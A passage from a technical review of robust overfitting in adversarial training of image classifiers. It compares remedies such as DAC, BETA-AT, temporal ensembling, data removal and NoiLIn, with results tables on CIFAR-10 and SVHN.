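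The proof defines adversarial certainty as (2R² − 2R + 1)/8, where R is the accuracy on training adversaries, instead of using logit variance. This value falls as R falls from 1 towards 1/2, so "less certain" here means "misclassified more often". The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a stronger training attack prepares this classifier better for a still stronger test attack. That claim is plausible for real networks too. When Zhang and colleagues raised the training budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 12/255, in runs that used their own method, final accuracy at a test budget of 8/255 rose from 45.55% to 47.96%.

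The theorem also does not apply to robust overfitting itself. All its accuracies are over the whole data distribution, so there is no finite training set to overfit, and a single gradient step has no early and late phases. A second theorem allows the attack to shift the strong feature as well, under extra conditions on w, but it still covers only one step of a linear classifier.

### Lowering certainty during training

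The method that Zhang and colleagues propose is called DAC, for Decrease Adversarial Certainty. It adds one weight update to each iteration of adversarial training:

$$\theta_{t+\frac12} = \theta_t - \lambda \nabla_\theta \mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_{t+\frac12} - \gamma \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+\frac12})$$

PGD first perturbs the training images against the current weights θ_t. DAC computes the logit variance on these adversaries and takes a gradient descent step of size λ to reduce it. PGD then perturbs the original images against the updated weights. Finally, DAC takes an ordinary training step of size γ to lower the cross-entropy on the new adversaries. This step starts from the updated weights, so it keeps the first update.

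The first update has to be limited because a network could reduce its adversarial certainty to zero by giving every class the same logit on every image, and adversaries made against such a network would be useless for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the intermediate weights to stay within a "feasible" region around the current ones, which in practice means choosing λ carefully.

They tested DAC over 200 epochs with Rice and colleagues' learning-rate schedule. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best and last checkpoints, under twenty-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

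| Dataset and network | Training | PGD, best | PGD, last | Fall | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Plain | 49.23 | 41.51 | 7.7 | 45.71 | 39.66 | 6.1 |
| | Plain + DAC | 52.20 | 45.55 | 6.7 | 48.20 | 42.78 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Plain | 55.31 | 47.25 | 8.1 | 51.94 | 45.84 | 6.1 |
| | Plain + DAC | 57.93 | 52.02 | 5.9 | 53.33 | 49.75 | 3.6 |
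| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 58.78 | 51.51 | 7.3 | 52.63 | 47.74 | 4.9 |
| | TRADES + DAC | 60.96 | 58.97 | 2.0 | 53.99 | 51.80 | 2.2 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | Plain | 53.43 | 46.81 | 6.6 | 49.50 | 41.71 | 7.8 |
| | Plain + DAC | 67.95 | 60.42 | 7.5 | 50.42 | 42.33 | 8.1 |

DAC raised accuracy at both checkpoints in all four comparisons, but its effect on the late fall in accuracy was much less consistent. With TRADES on the WideResNet-34, the fall under PGD shrank from 7.3 points to 2.0. With plain training on the PreActResNet-18, it shrank only from 7.7 to 6.7, and on SVHN it grew from 6.6 to 7.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DAC significantly mitigates robust overfitting, which is too strong for the last two cases.

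Early stopping alone also does better than DAC alone. Under AutoAttack, the best checkpoint of the original method beats the last checkpoint with DAC in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. DAC is more useful when combined with early stopping, adding 0.9 to 2.5 points. This gain is worthwhile, but it comes from raising peak robust accuracy rather than preventing the later decline.

Clean accuracy usually improved too, rising from 82.9% to 84.6% at the last checkpoint for the PreActResNet-18. It fell in some cases, such as from 85.9% to 85.1% at the best checkpoint of the plainly trained WideResNet-34. The paper has no calibration figures, so it is unclear whether lower certainty on training adversaries made the networks better calibrated on test adversaries or on clean images.

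### The SVHN result under PGD and AutoAttack

On SVHN, DAC raised the best checkpoint's accuracy by 14.5 points under PGD, to 67.95%, and by 0.9 points under AutoAttack, to 50.42%. The gap between the two grew from 3.9 to 17.5 points. Both figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, so the lower one is closer to the true value. With DAC, at least 17.5% of the test images had a successful perturbation that twenty-step PGD failed to find.

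DAC may have changed how the loss varies around each image, so that following the gradient led PGD away from the perturbations that work. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the DAC network's accuracy by 3.1 points but the plain network's by only 0.7, which suggests that 20 steps were not enough. The usual cause, vanishing gradients from very large logits, seems less likely. Croce and Hein broke a defence with that problem by dividing its logits by a constant, but DAC makes logit variance smaller. The DAC network also scored 65.09% under the CW attack, which maximises a difference between logits and so does not depend on the softmax.

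Logit squeezing, a similar technique, had this problem before. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) tried it to discourage overconfidence by penalising the size of the logits. If a network's logits average zero, their variance is their squared norm divided by the number of classes, so DAC's first update is close to logit squeezing on adversaries. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that logit squeezing distorts the loss surface and makes gradient-based attacks fail without providing robustness. Running PGD with many random restarts and searching over its settings helped find the missed adversarial examples. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), however, reports that logit squeezing can slightly improve robustness against attacks that use no gradients.

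DAC's results on CIFAR-10 are more convincing. For the PreActResNet-18, the best checkpoint gained 3.0 points under PGD and 2.5 under AutoAttack, so most of that improvement seems to be real. For TRADES on the WideResNet-34, the last checkpoint gained 7.5 points under PGD but 4.1 under AutoAttack. DAC reduced the late fall in robust accuracy from 7.3 to 2.0 points under PGD and from 4.9 to 2.2 under AutoAttack, so the reduction under PGD is partly an effect of the weaker attack.

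### Does lower certainty cause the improvement?

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from short experiments. Zhang and colleagues took a checkpoint every 20 epochs from runs of plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that emphasises misclassified examples. They trained each checkpoint for one more epoch, once with DAC and once without. Across these checkpoints, DAC gave lower adversarial certainty and higher robust test accuracy. Because both versions started from the same weights, differences earlier in training cannot explain the result.

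However, DAC also helped checkpoints from before robust overfitting began, which suggests it improves adversarial training in general. Another experiment with the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 varied the epoch at which DAC starts.

| DAC starts at epoch | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.23 | 41.51 |
| 151 | 49.85 | 45.68 |
| 101 | 50.49 | 45.84 |
| 1 | 52.20 | 45.55 |

DAC improves the last checkpoint by about four points no matter when it starts, but it improves the peak by three points only if it runs from the beginning. These look like two separate effects. Only the first directly concerns robust overfitting, and it recovers roughly half of the original 7.7-point fall.

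Certainty does not seem to be the whole explanation, because lowering it further does not always help. Zhang and colleagues trained the last checkpoint of a plain run for one more epoch with DAC, using step sizes λ from 0.1 to 2.0. Adversarial certainty fell steadily as the step size grew, but robust test accuracy rose only up to a step size of 1.3 and then declined. When they split a step of 0.7 into as many as ten smaller ones, the benefit again grew and then shrank as certainty fell. When they started from the best checkpoint, the gains were smaller and there was no decline up to 2.0.

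Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the weights had left the feasible region. They may be right, but they define the region only implicitly, and the main sign that a network has left it is that robustness stops improving. This makes it hard to refute the claim that lower certainty helps inside the region. The experiment does show that certainty alone does not determine robustness, since networks with very low certainty were less robust than networks with moderate certainty.

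Halving every logit divides adversarial certainty by four but changes no decisions, so worst-case robust accuracy stays the same. Any real benefit from lowering certainty must come from other changes in the network or from the effect of smaller logits on later training. The second is realistic because smaller logits can produce larger gradients. If the logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, halving them raises the size of the gradient on the correct logit from 0.13 to 0.33. DAC's first update may therefore limit logit growth, so that examples the network already classifies correctly keep influencing training.

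Logit variance does not seem to be essential either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with confidence in DAC's first update, the PreActResNet-18 reached 51.14% at its best checkpoint and 44.40% at its last. With entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, it reached 51.00% and 44.27%. Variance did better, at 52.20% and 45.55%, but confidence and entropy each gave roughly two thirds of that improvement. This supports the idea that restraining the network's certainty helps.

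It is harder to tell whether the less certain adversaries are responsible, as the paper's title implies. DAC's first update changes the weights, and the next attack targets those changed weights, so the network and its adversaries change together. A faster version, DAC_Reg, partly separates the two by leaving out the intermediate weights and adding a multiple of adversarial certainty to the training loss. An epoch takes 80 seconds instead of 143. On the PreActResNet-18, DAC_Reg reached 50.86% at its best checkpoint and 45.39% at its last, which is about half of DAC's gain at the peak and nearly all of its gain at the end of training. Most of the gain at the end of training thus seems to come from the penalty itself, and generating adversaries against an intermediate network adds little.

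On the WideResNet-34, DAC_Reg reached 48.91% at its best checkpoint and 48.81% at its last. The late drop was gone, but the best checkpoint was 6.4 points worse than with plain training. A small gap between the best and last checkpoints therefore does not prove success, because a method can also close the gap by lowering the peak.

Other remedies also lower adversarial certainty, though they weren't designed to. Zhang and colleagues measured it in networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a method from the literature on flat minima, and with consistency regularisation, which encourages similar predictions on differently augmented versions of a perturbed image. Both methods reduced adversarial certainty and improved robustness. When weight perturbation was added to plain adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only 0.6 points, from 49.33% at the best checkpoint to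 48.75% at the last. Adding DAC raised these figures to 49.96% and 49.80%.

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that certainty matters even for methods built on other ideas. The small extra gain from DAC is consistent with that, since the other methods may already have most of the same effect. But certainty could equally be a symptom, because a network that fits its training adversaries less closely will usually have less extreme logits on them, whatever the reason. A useful control would be to shrink the logits on training adversaries by rescaling alone, continue training, and compare the result with DAC at the same level of certainty. If robustness improved equally, the likely cause would be logit size; otherwise, it would be some other effect of DAC's first update.

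### The surrogate loss as a rival explanation

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the training objective. The goal is to minimise the number of perturbed images that the network misclassifies. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so adversarial training uses cross-entropy as a smooth substitute, or surrogate. The attack maximises the same cross-entropy that training minimises, which makes the standard formulation a zero-sum game.

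Cross-entropy is a sensible surrogate for training because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimising it limits the error. But an attack that maximises cross-entropy can raise the loss a great deal without changing the prediction, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two probability vectors that an attack might have to choose between. With ten classes and the first one correct, they could look like this:

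| Outcome | Correct class | Second class | Each other class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example even if it finds the exact maximum. In an appendix, the paper gives a linear classifier with three classes for which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the prediction correct, while another perturbation of the same size changes it.

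Their alternative gives the attack a different objective. For each wrong class j, it maximises the margin

$$M_j = z_j - z_y$$

which is positive exactly when the network prefers class j to the correct class y. The attack, called BETA, runs once for every wrong class, keeps the perturbation with the largest margin, and passes it to an ordinary cross-entropy training step. Robey and colleagues prove that an exact maximiser of the margin is an adversarial example whenever one exists. In practice gradient steps find only approximate maxima, so the guarantee does not carry over in full. BETA-AT, the training method from the previous section, uses this attack. On CIFAR-10 it needs nine targeted attacks per image instead of one.

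The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. APGD is the version of PGD with an adaptive step size that AutoAttack includes.

| Training method | PGD-40, best (%) | PGD-40, last (%) | APGD, best (%) | APGD, last (%) | Clean, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 | 83.21 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 | 81.42 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 | 85.30 |
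| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 | 81.72 |

With ten attack steps, BETA-AT lost 0.2 points of robust accuracy under forty-step PGD, compared with 6.5 for ordinary PGD training. Unlike DAC_Reg on the WideResNet-34, it did this without lowering peak robustness much, and its final clean accuracy was two points higher. But its best checkpoint was no more robust than that of PGD training. The twenty-step version was more robust, but it used twice as many attack steps per class as its competitors.

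The size of the fall in robust accuracy that BETA-AT prevents is also uncertain. Under APGD, PGD training lost only 1.7 points. Its last checkpoint scored 42.62% under APGD and 39.45% under forty-step PGD, although APGD is usually the stronger attack. BETA-AT's advantage at the end of training is therefore either 5.6 points or 1.5, depending on the attack.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from training on the wrong surrogate for classification error, cross-entropy. The mismatch between the two exists from the first epoch, so it does not explain why robust test accuracy rises for a hundred epochs before it falls. It also does not explain the gap between training and test images. If weak attacks were the main problem, one would expect the network to do well under PGD and badly under stronger attacks on both sets. In robust overfitting, the same attack instead gives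 much higher accuracy on the training set than on the test set.

Weight perturbation also removed nearly all of the late fall in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, as did training with 500,000 generated images in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Both methods kept a surrogate loss in the attack, so the zero-sum surrogate is not sufficient to cause robust overfitting. It may still contribute when the training set is small, and BETA-AT is good evidence that changing the attack can help.

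The two explanations could both be partly right. BETA-AT still minimises cross-entropy in its training step, which rewards larger logits. If adversarial certainty on its training adversaries rose as much as in PGD training while robust test accuracy stayed level, rising certainty could not be enough to cause the fall. If certainty stayed low, BETA-AT might work for the same reason as DAC. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy but not certainty, so their results fit either outcome.

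Researchers have not settled on a cause of robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites recent explanations based on training dynamics, the stability of the training algorithm and particular subsets of adversarial examples. Wei and colleagues propose one based on the features of each class. Adversarial certainty is an average over all training images, so it does not distinguish a network that becomes slightly more certain about every image from one that becomes much more certain about a few difficult ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks become highly confident on the clean and perturbed versions of individual training images at the same time, which it treats as a form of memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces the late fall in robustness to a subset of images that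 the network can fit only by memorising noise.

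## Memorised labels and the examples behind the overconfidence

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to difficult images in particular. They argue that late in training the network memorises these images' one-hot labels and predicts them with near certainty even under attack, although the perturbed images are too ambiguous to justify that confidence.

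### Adversarial training with random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels. These labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can learn them only by memorising. PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on training adversaries when the labels were true. With random labels, TRADES still came close to 100%, but PGD training failed to converge.

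TRADES's success shows that the network is large enough to memorise the perturbed images, so PGD training must fail for another reason. The TRADES loss combines cross-entropy on the clean images with a penalty for predicting differently on the perturbed ones. During the first 25 epochs its clean training accuracy began to rise while its robust training accuracy did not, so it memorised the clean images first. PGD training has to fit the perturbed images from the start, and a small change in the weights can change the perturbation that the attack finds. Dong, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the gradient can then change:

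$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

Here L is the loss on a clean image, J is the loss on its worst perturbation, and K limits how fast the gradient of L changes as the image changes. As the two sets of weights get closer, the first term on the right approaches zero but the second does not. An upper bound alone does not prove that the gradients are unstable, but the measured gradients of PGD training did change abruptly near the initial weights. When PGD training began with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss, the models learned the random labels too.

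These experiments show that memorisation is possible, but they don't show that it happens with true labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels until training stopped converging. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did little to stop TRADES from memorising, which fits Rice and colleagues' finding that standard regularisation worked poorly.

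### Labels that are right in class but wrong in degree

Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that even when a one-hot label names the right class, its target probability of 1 can be too high. They do not claim that CIFAR-10 has many wrong labels.

Suppose a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog, and the attack strengthens the resemblance. If 60% of the images that look like the perturbed one are cats and 40% are dogs, the best prediction is "cat" with 0.6 confidence. But training on the one-hot label keeps raising the confidence. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the loss on this training image, but on new images that look the same it raises the average loss from 0.67 to 1.85, because 40% of them are dogs.

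An attack with a larger perturbation budget can make more images ambiguous, so Dong, Xu and colleagues count the absence of robust overfitting at small budgets as evidence for their explanation. They also trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by their adversarial loss under each network. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical order, so how difficult an image is seems to depend on the image rather than on the network.

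Neither finding shows that fitting the difficult images causes the fall in robust accuracy. Larger budgets make training harder in several ways, and an image can be consistently difficult without being ambiguous. The cat example explains poor calibration better than it explains lower accuracy, since the network still predicts "cat", which is the best guess. For accuracy to fall, fitting these images must also change which class the network predicts for other images.

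### Keeping predictions close to their past average

The remedy that Dong, Xu and colleagues propose, temporal ensembling, discourages the network from moving far from its own earlier predictions. For each training image $x_i$ it keeps a running average $p_i$ of the class probabilities that the network gives to the clean version, and updates it every epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

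It then adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on the perturbed image $x_i'$:

$$L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat p_i\|^2$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The weight w rises gradually to 30, which leaves the network free to learn the easier images early on. Suppose the average is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Raising the cat probability on the perturbed image from 0.7 to 0.99 would save 0.35 in cross-entropy but add about 5 in penalty at full weight.

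The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Fall | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 | 84.82 |
| | Plain + temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 | 82.79 |
| SVHN | Plain | 46.61 | 38.24 | 8.37 | 90.55 |
| | Plain + temporal ensembling | 51.44 | 50.61 | 0.83 | 90.91 |
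| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.61 | 23.40 | 1.21 | 56.32 |
| | TRADES + temporal ensembling | 25.27 | 24.55 | 0.72 | 58.72 |

With plain training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, temporal ensembling does better than early stopping. Its last checkpoint is more robust than the best checkpoint without it, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, the two checkpoints are almost equally robust. DAC's last checkpoint did not beat early stopping in any of the four comparisons above.

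The penalty applies to every image, so these results do not show that the difficult ones were responsible. It probably affects difficult images most, because the average for an easy image is already close to the one-hot label. Confirming that the difficult images were responsible would require an experiment that treats them differently from the easy ones.

### Removing difficult images before training

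Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ran such an experiment by leaving difficult images out. They scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack. In a 160-epoch run, an image that the network gets wrong for the first 80 epochs and right for the remaining 80 scores 0.5. They ranked the images by this score, averaged the ranks over ten runs, and called the lowest-ranked images low-quality.

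The network learns low-quality images late, gives their true classes low probabilities and places them near its decision boundary. Many of them also look ambiguous to people, although Dong, Liu and Shang inspected samples and concluded that the problem was not simply wrong labels. The term "low-quality" applies only to the images' use in adversarial training. In ordinary training, the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean test accuracy than the high-quality half.

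They then removed increasing numbers of images and trained a PreActResNet-18 from scratch on the rest. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the images with PGD training, or about 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number at random usually did not eliminate it, so the smaller training set cannot explain the improvement. Repetition alone cannot cause robust overfitting, because robust accuracy no longer falls even though the network still trains on every remaining image once per epoch.

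Removing these examples helps the best checkpoint much less. The next table shows how leaving out the lowest-ranked 20% affects the best checkpoint, again measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Images removed | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 48.12 | 83.92 |
| PGD | 20% | 48.24 | 82.26 |
| TRADES | None | 48.18 | 81.73 |
| TRADES | 20% | 49.35 | 78.16 |

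With PGD training, removing the difficult images brings a negligible gain of 0.12 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. In a test on networks of different depths, the benefit shrank as the networks got larger, and removal lowered the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34. A larger network may be able to learn something useful from the difficult images. Dong, Liu and Shang recommend removal as a way to study the problem, not as a defence.

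### Removing images with a small loss

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* reports an apparently opposite result. Its experiments removed training adversaries according to their current loss instead of a ranking fixed in advance. When a PreActResNet-18 skipped adversaries in a chosen low-loss range from the beginning of training, robust overfitting disappeared. When it skipped adversaries with a large loss from about epoch 100, just before overfitting would normally begin, robust accuracy still fell. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network and with an ℓ2 budget.

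The paper concludes that adversarial examples with small loss cause robust overfitting, and contrasts this with Dong, Xu and colleagues' emphasis on difficult images. It argues that as the network becomes more robust during training, the attack can no longer turn some images into challenging examples, and that fitting these weak examples more closely then does harm.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because loss is measured at one point in training and learning stability over the whole run. For example, an image might have a loss of 2.0 at epoch 90 and 0.2 at epoch 150. Dong, Liu and Shang would rank it low in learning stability because the network learned it late, and the other experiment would remove it at epoch 150 because its loss is small.

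There is some evidence that low-quality images contribute most to robust overfitting. *Understanding Robust Overfitting* separated the adversarial examples whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 from those whose loss became small afterwards. The later group caused most of the overfitting. Its images had been harder for the network, as one would expect of low-quality images.

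The paper also uses "small" loosely. Its training method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), counts a loss as small if it is below 1.5 on CIFAR-10 or below 4.0 on CIFAR-100. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a true-class probability of 0.22, and a loss of 4.0 to 0.018, which is hardly better than the 0.01 of a uniform guess among a hundred classes. The network still misclassifies many images with losses below these thresholds.

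The results of the two removal studies still seem to conflict. If difficult images cause the fall, skipping large-loss adversaries from epoch 100 should have helped, since many difficult images presumably had a large loss then, but it didn't. Perhaps the network never fits the hardest images, so removing them changes little, while it goes on to memorise those of middling difficulty. But Dong, Xu and colleagues also tried co-teaching, in which two networks choose training images for each other, normally ones with a small loss. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the late fall under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.1, so avoiding large-loss images may help after all, though co-teaching changes more than the choice of images. Neither group compared the images it removed with the other's. Someone could do this by checking the learning stability of the images whose loss becomes small after epoch 100.

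MLCAT gives mixed support to the small-loss explanation. It keeps all the images but raises the loss on those whose loss is below the threshold. One version scales each small loss up to the threshold. Another shifts the weights before each training step to raise the loss on the small-loss images. The accuracies below are for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the last row is for ordinary adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the weights without separating the images by loss.

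| Training | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |

Loss scaling seems to remove robust overfitting under PGD, but under AutoAttack the network is about 20 points less robust than a plainly trained one at its best. This weakness was expected, and the paper uses loss scaling to test its explanation, not as a defence. The test is not very informative, because multiplying a loss makes the gradient larger without changing its direction. This works like a higher learning rate on the small-loss images, which is not the same as limiting the network's confidence in them.

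MLCAT with weight perturbation improves robustness, and its accuracy under AutoAttack falls only 0.4 points late in training. But ordinary weight perturbation achieves most of the improvement without treating small-loss images differently. Concentrating on those images adds 0.8 points at the best checkpoint and 0.6 at the last.

### Why fitting difficult images could change other predictions

Dong, Liu and Shang suggest a way that memorising an ambiguous image could lower accuracy on others. Once a network is fairly robust, an attack can fool it only by adding recognisable features of another class. If the attack makes an ambiguous ship look like an aeroplane and the training label is still "ship", the network learns to treat aeroplane features as signs of a ship and becomes worse at recognising aeroplanes.

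To test this, they took the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained network and trained it for 30 more epochs with attacks aimed at a single class. In one run, the attack made every image look more like an aeroplane, except the aeroplanes, which it pushed towards "truck". Robust test accuracy on aeroplanes was significantly lower than in runs where the attack aimed at cars or ships, while accuracy on the other classes was about the same. Accuracy on cars and ships was likewise lower when they were the target. When they used only high-quality images for the extra training, the differences were insignificant.

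This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the target changed which class was harmed, and the effect depended on the difficult images. But ordinary adversarial training does not aim every attack at one class, so the harm is presumably spread across more classes.

Wei and colleagues suggest a related mechanism that does not depend on difficult images. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a feature that responds to wheels raises the logits of both classes. This helps the network tell a car from a bird, but it also leaves some probability on "truck", which the loss penalises when the one-hot label is "car". Early in training, when the loss is large, such shared features are worth learning. Later, the network can reduce its training loss further by relying on features specific to one class, but robust test accuracy falls because the network loses useful information.

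They measured this in the last layer, where each logit is a sum of features multiplied by weights. For each class, they averaged these products over perturbed test images, then calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities is called class attribution similarity. In a CIFAR-10 run with the usual budget, this score changed as follows.

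| Checkpoint | Class attribution similarity | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9 |
| Best | 25.6 | 47.8 |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5 |

The score sums the similarities of 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the average similarity per pair fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. At a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the two checkpoints did not differ significantly.

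A toy problem shows why an attack would discourage shared features. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Training minimises the largest margin by which a wrong class can beat the correct one under attack, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The optimal weights work out as

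$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi} - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The extra term in $w_2$ arises because the attack can target either of two wrong classes. An image contains two shared features, and each rules out a different wrong class. The attack targets the class whose feature is weaker in that image, and this weaker feature has a mean of only μ − σ/√π. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a budget of 0.2 gives $w_1$ = 0.60 and $w_2$ = 0.32, while a budget of 0.4 gives $w_1$ = 0.20 and $w_2$ = 0. Wei and colleagues prove that increasing $w_2$ from 0 to $w_1$ always raises the probability of a correct prediction under attack, so training at the larger budget discards a feature that would have helped.

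The toy problem compares budgets at the end of training and has no finite training set, so it does not explain why a real network first learns shared features and then drops them. The measurements show this change but do not establish that it causes the fall in robust accuracy. At epoch 10, the network had almost twice the similarity score of the last checkpoint but was less robust. A network that drives all its training predictions towards one-hot labels will also tend to separate its classes more sharply, so the falling score could be another sign of growing certainty.

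*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* argues more broadly that networks over-memorise particular training patterns in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting, and proposes one framework, DOM, to counter all three. As mentioned earlier, confidence rises on both the clean and perturbed versions of an image, which suggests that the network learns to recognise the individual image and not only its latest perturbation. However, over-memorisation also occurs in ordinary training, so it cannot by itself explain why robust test accuracy falls while clean accuracy often improves. A full explanation also needs a reason why memorisation does more damage under attack, such as ambiguous adversaries or lost features.

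### Training with deliberately wrong labels

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, found that adding completely wrong labels can reduce robust overfitting. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unsuitable labels cause it. Their method replaces a random selection of training labels with wrong ones and makes a new selection every epoch. It starts with 5% of the labels and increases the share by a tenth whenever robust accuracy on validation images declines, up to a limit of 60%.

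The effect of wrong labels depends on where they are used. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used them only in the attack, robust accuracy fell. If a cat image is labelled "dog", the attack tries to make it look less like a dog, which can make it look more like a cat, so the network trains on an easy image instead of an adversarial one. When they used wrong labels only in the training step, robust overfitting became much weaker. Using them in both places, as NoiLIn does, worked about as well.

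The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10. The label-smoothing row uses fixed soft labels whose softness follows the same schedule as NoiLIn's share of wrong labels.

| Network | Training | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) | Fall | Clean, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain | 48.09 | 43.30 | 4.79 | 84.76 |
| | Label smoothing | 48.68 | 45.23 | 3.45 | 85.20 |
| | NoiLIn | 48.74 | 47.93 | 0.81 | 83.86 |
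| Wide ResNet | Plain | 51.06 | 45.29 | 5.77 | 87.13 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 52.21 | 50.32 | 1.89 | 86.25 |
| | NoiLIn | 52.50 | 50.62 | 1.88 | 86.43 |

On the ResNet-18, NoiLIn prevents most of the late drop in robust accuracy but raises the peak by only 0.65 points. Its last checkpoint is about as robust as the best one from plain training and has 1.9 points more clean accuracy, a modest advantage over early stopping. On the Wide ResNet, it performs almost exactly like temporal ensembling.

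NoiLIn is compatible with the findings of Dong, Xu and colleagues because its wrong labels keep changing. In their experiments with partly random labels, each wrong label stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise it, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew. In NoiLIn, an image of a cat may have the label "dog" in one epoch, "cat" in the next few and "ship" later, and the network cannot fit all of these confidently. If 40% of labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the network gets the lowest average loss by giving the true class a probability of 0.6. Above that, more confidence raises the loss on the wrong labels by more than it lowers it on the right ones.

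This limit on confidence explains only part of the improvement. The label-smoothing run had a similar target on average, yet its robust accuracy fell by 3.45 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to data diversity, because the network trains on a different version of the training set every epoch. In a sample of 30 images, the loss and gradient size did vary more between epochs with wrong labels than without. However, random labels would produce this variation whether or not it caused the improvement, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is only intuitive.

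The comparison nevertheless narrows down the label-noise explanation. An overconfident label seems to do most harm when it stays the same, because the network can then fit it more closely each time it trains on the image. NoiLIn prevents this but may worsen calibration. At its 60% limit, the loss-minimising probability for the true class is only 0.4, even for an unambiguous image. A network that learned this target and applied it to clean test images would be severely underconfident, since it classifies about 84% of them correctly.

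## Sharp minima and the rise in robust test loss

The shape of the loss around the final weights is another possible cause of robust overfitting, besides memorised labels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this shape for more than 60 adversarially trained networks. They found that as robust overfitting sets in, small changes to the weights raise the robust loss by more and more. They argue that adversarial training generalises better when it ends in a flat minimum, where the loss stays low if the weights change a little.

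### Why robust loss rises faster than robust error

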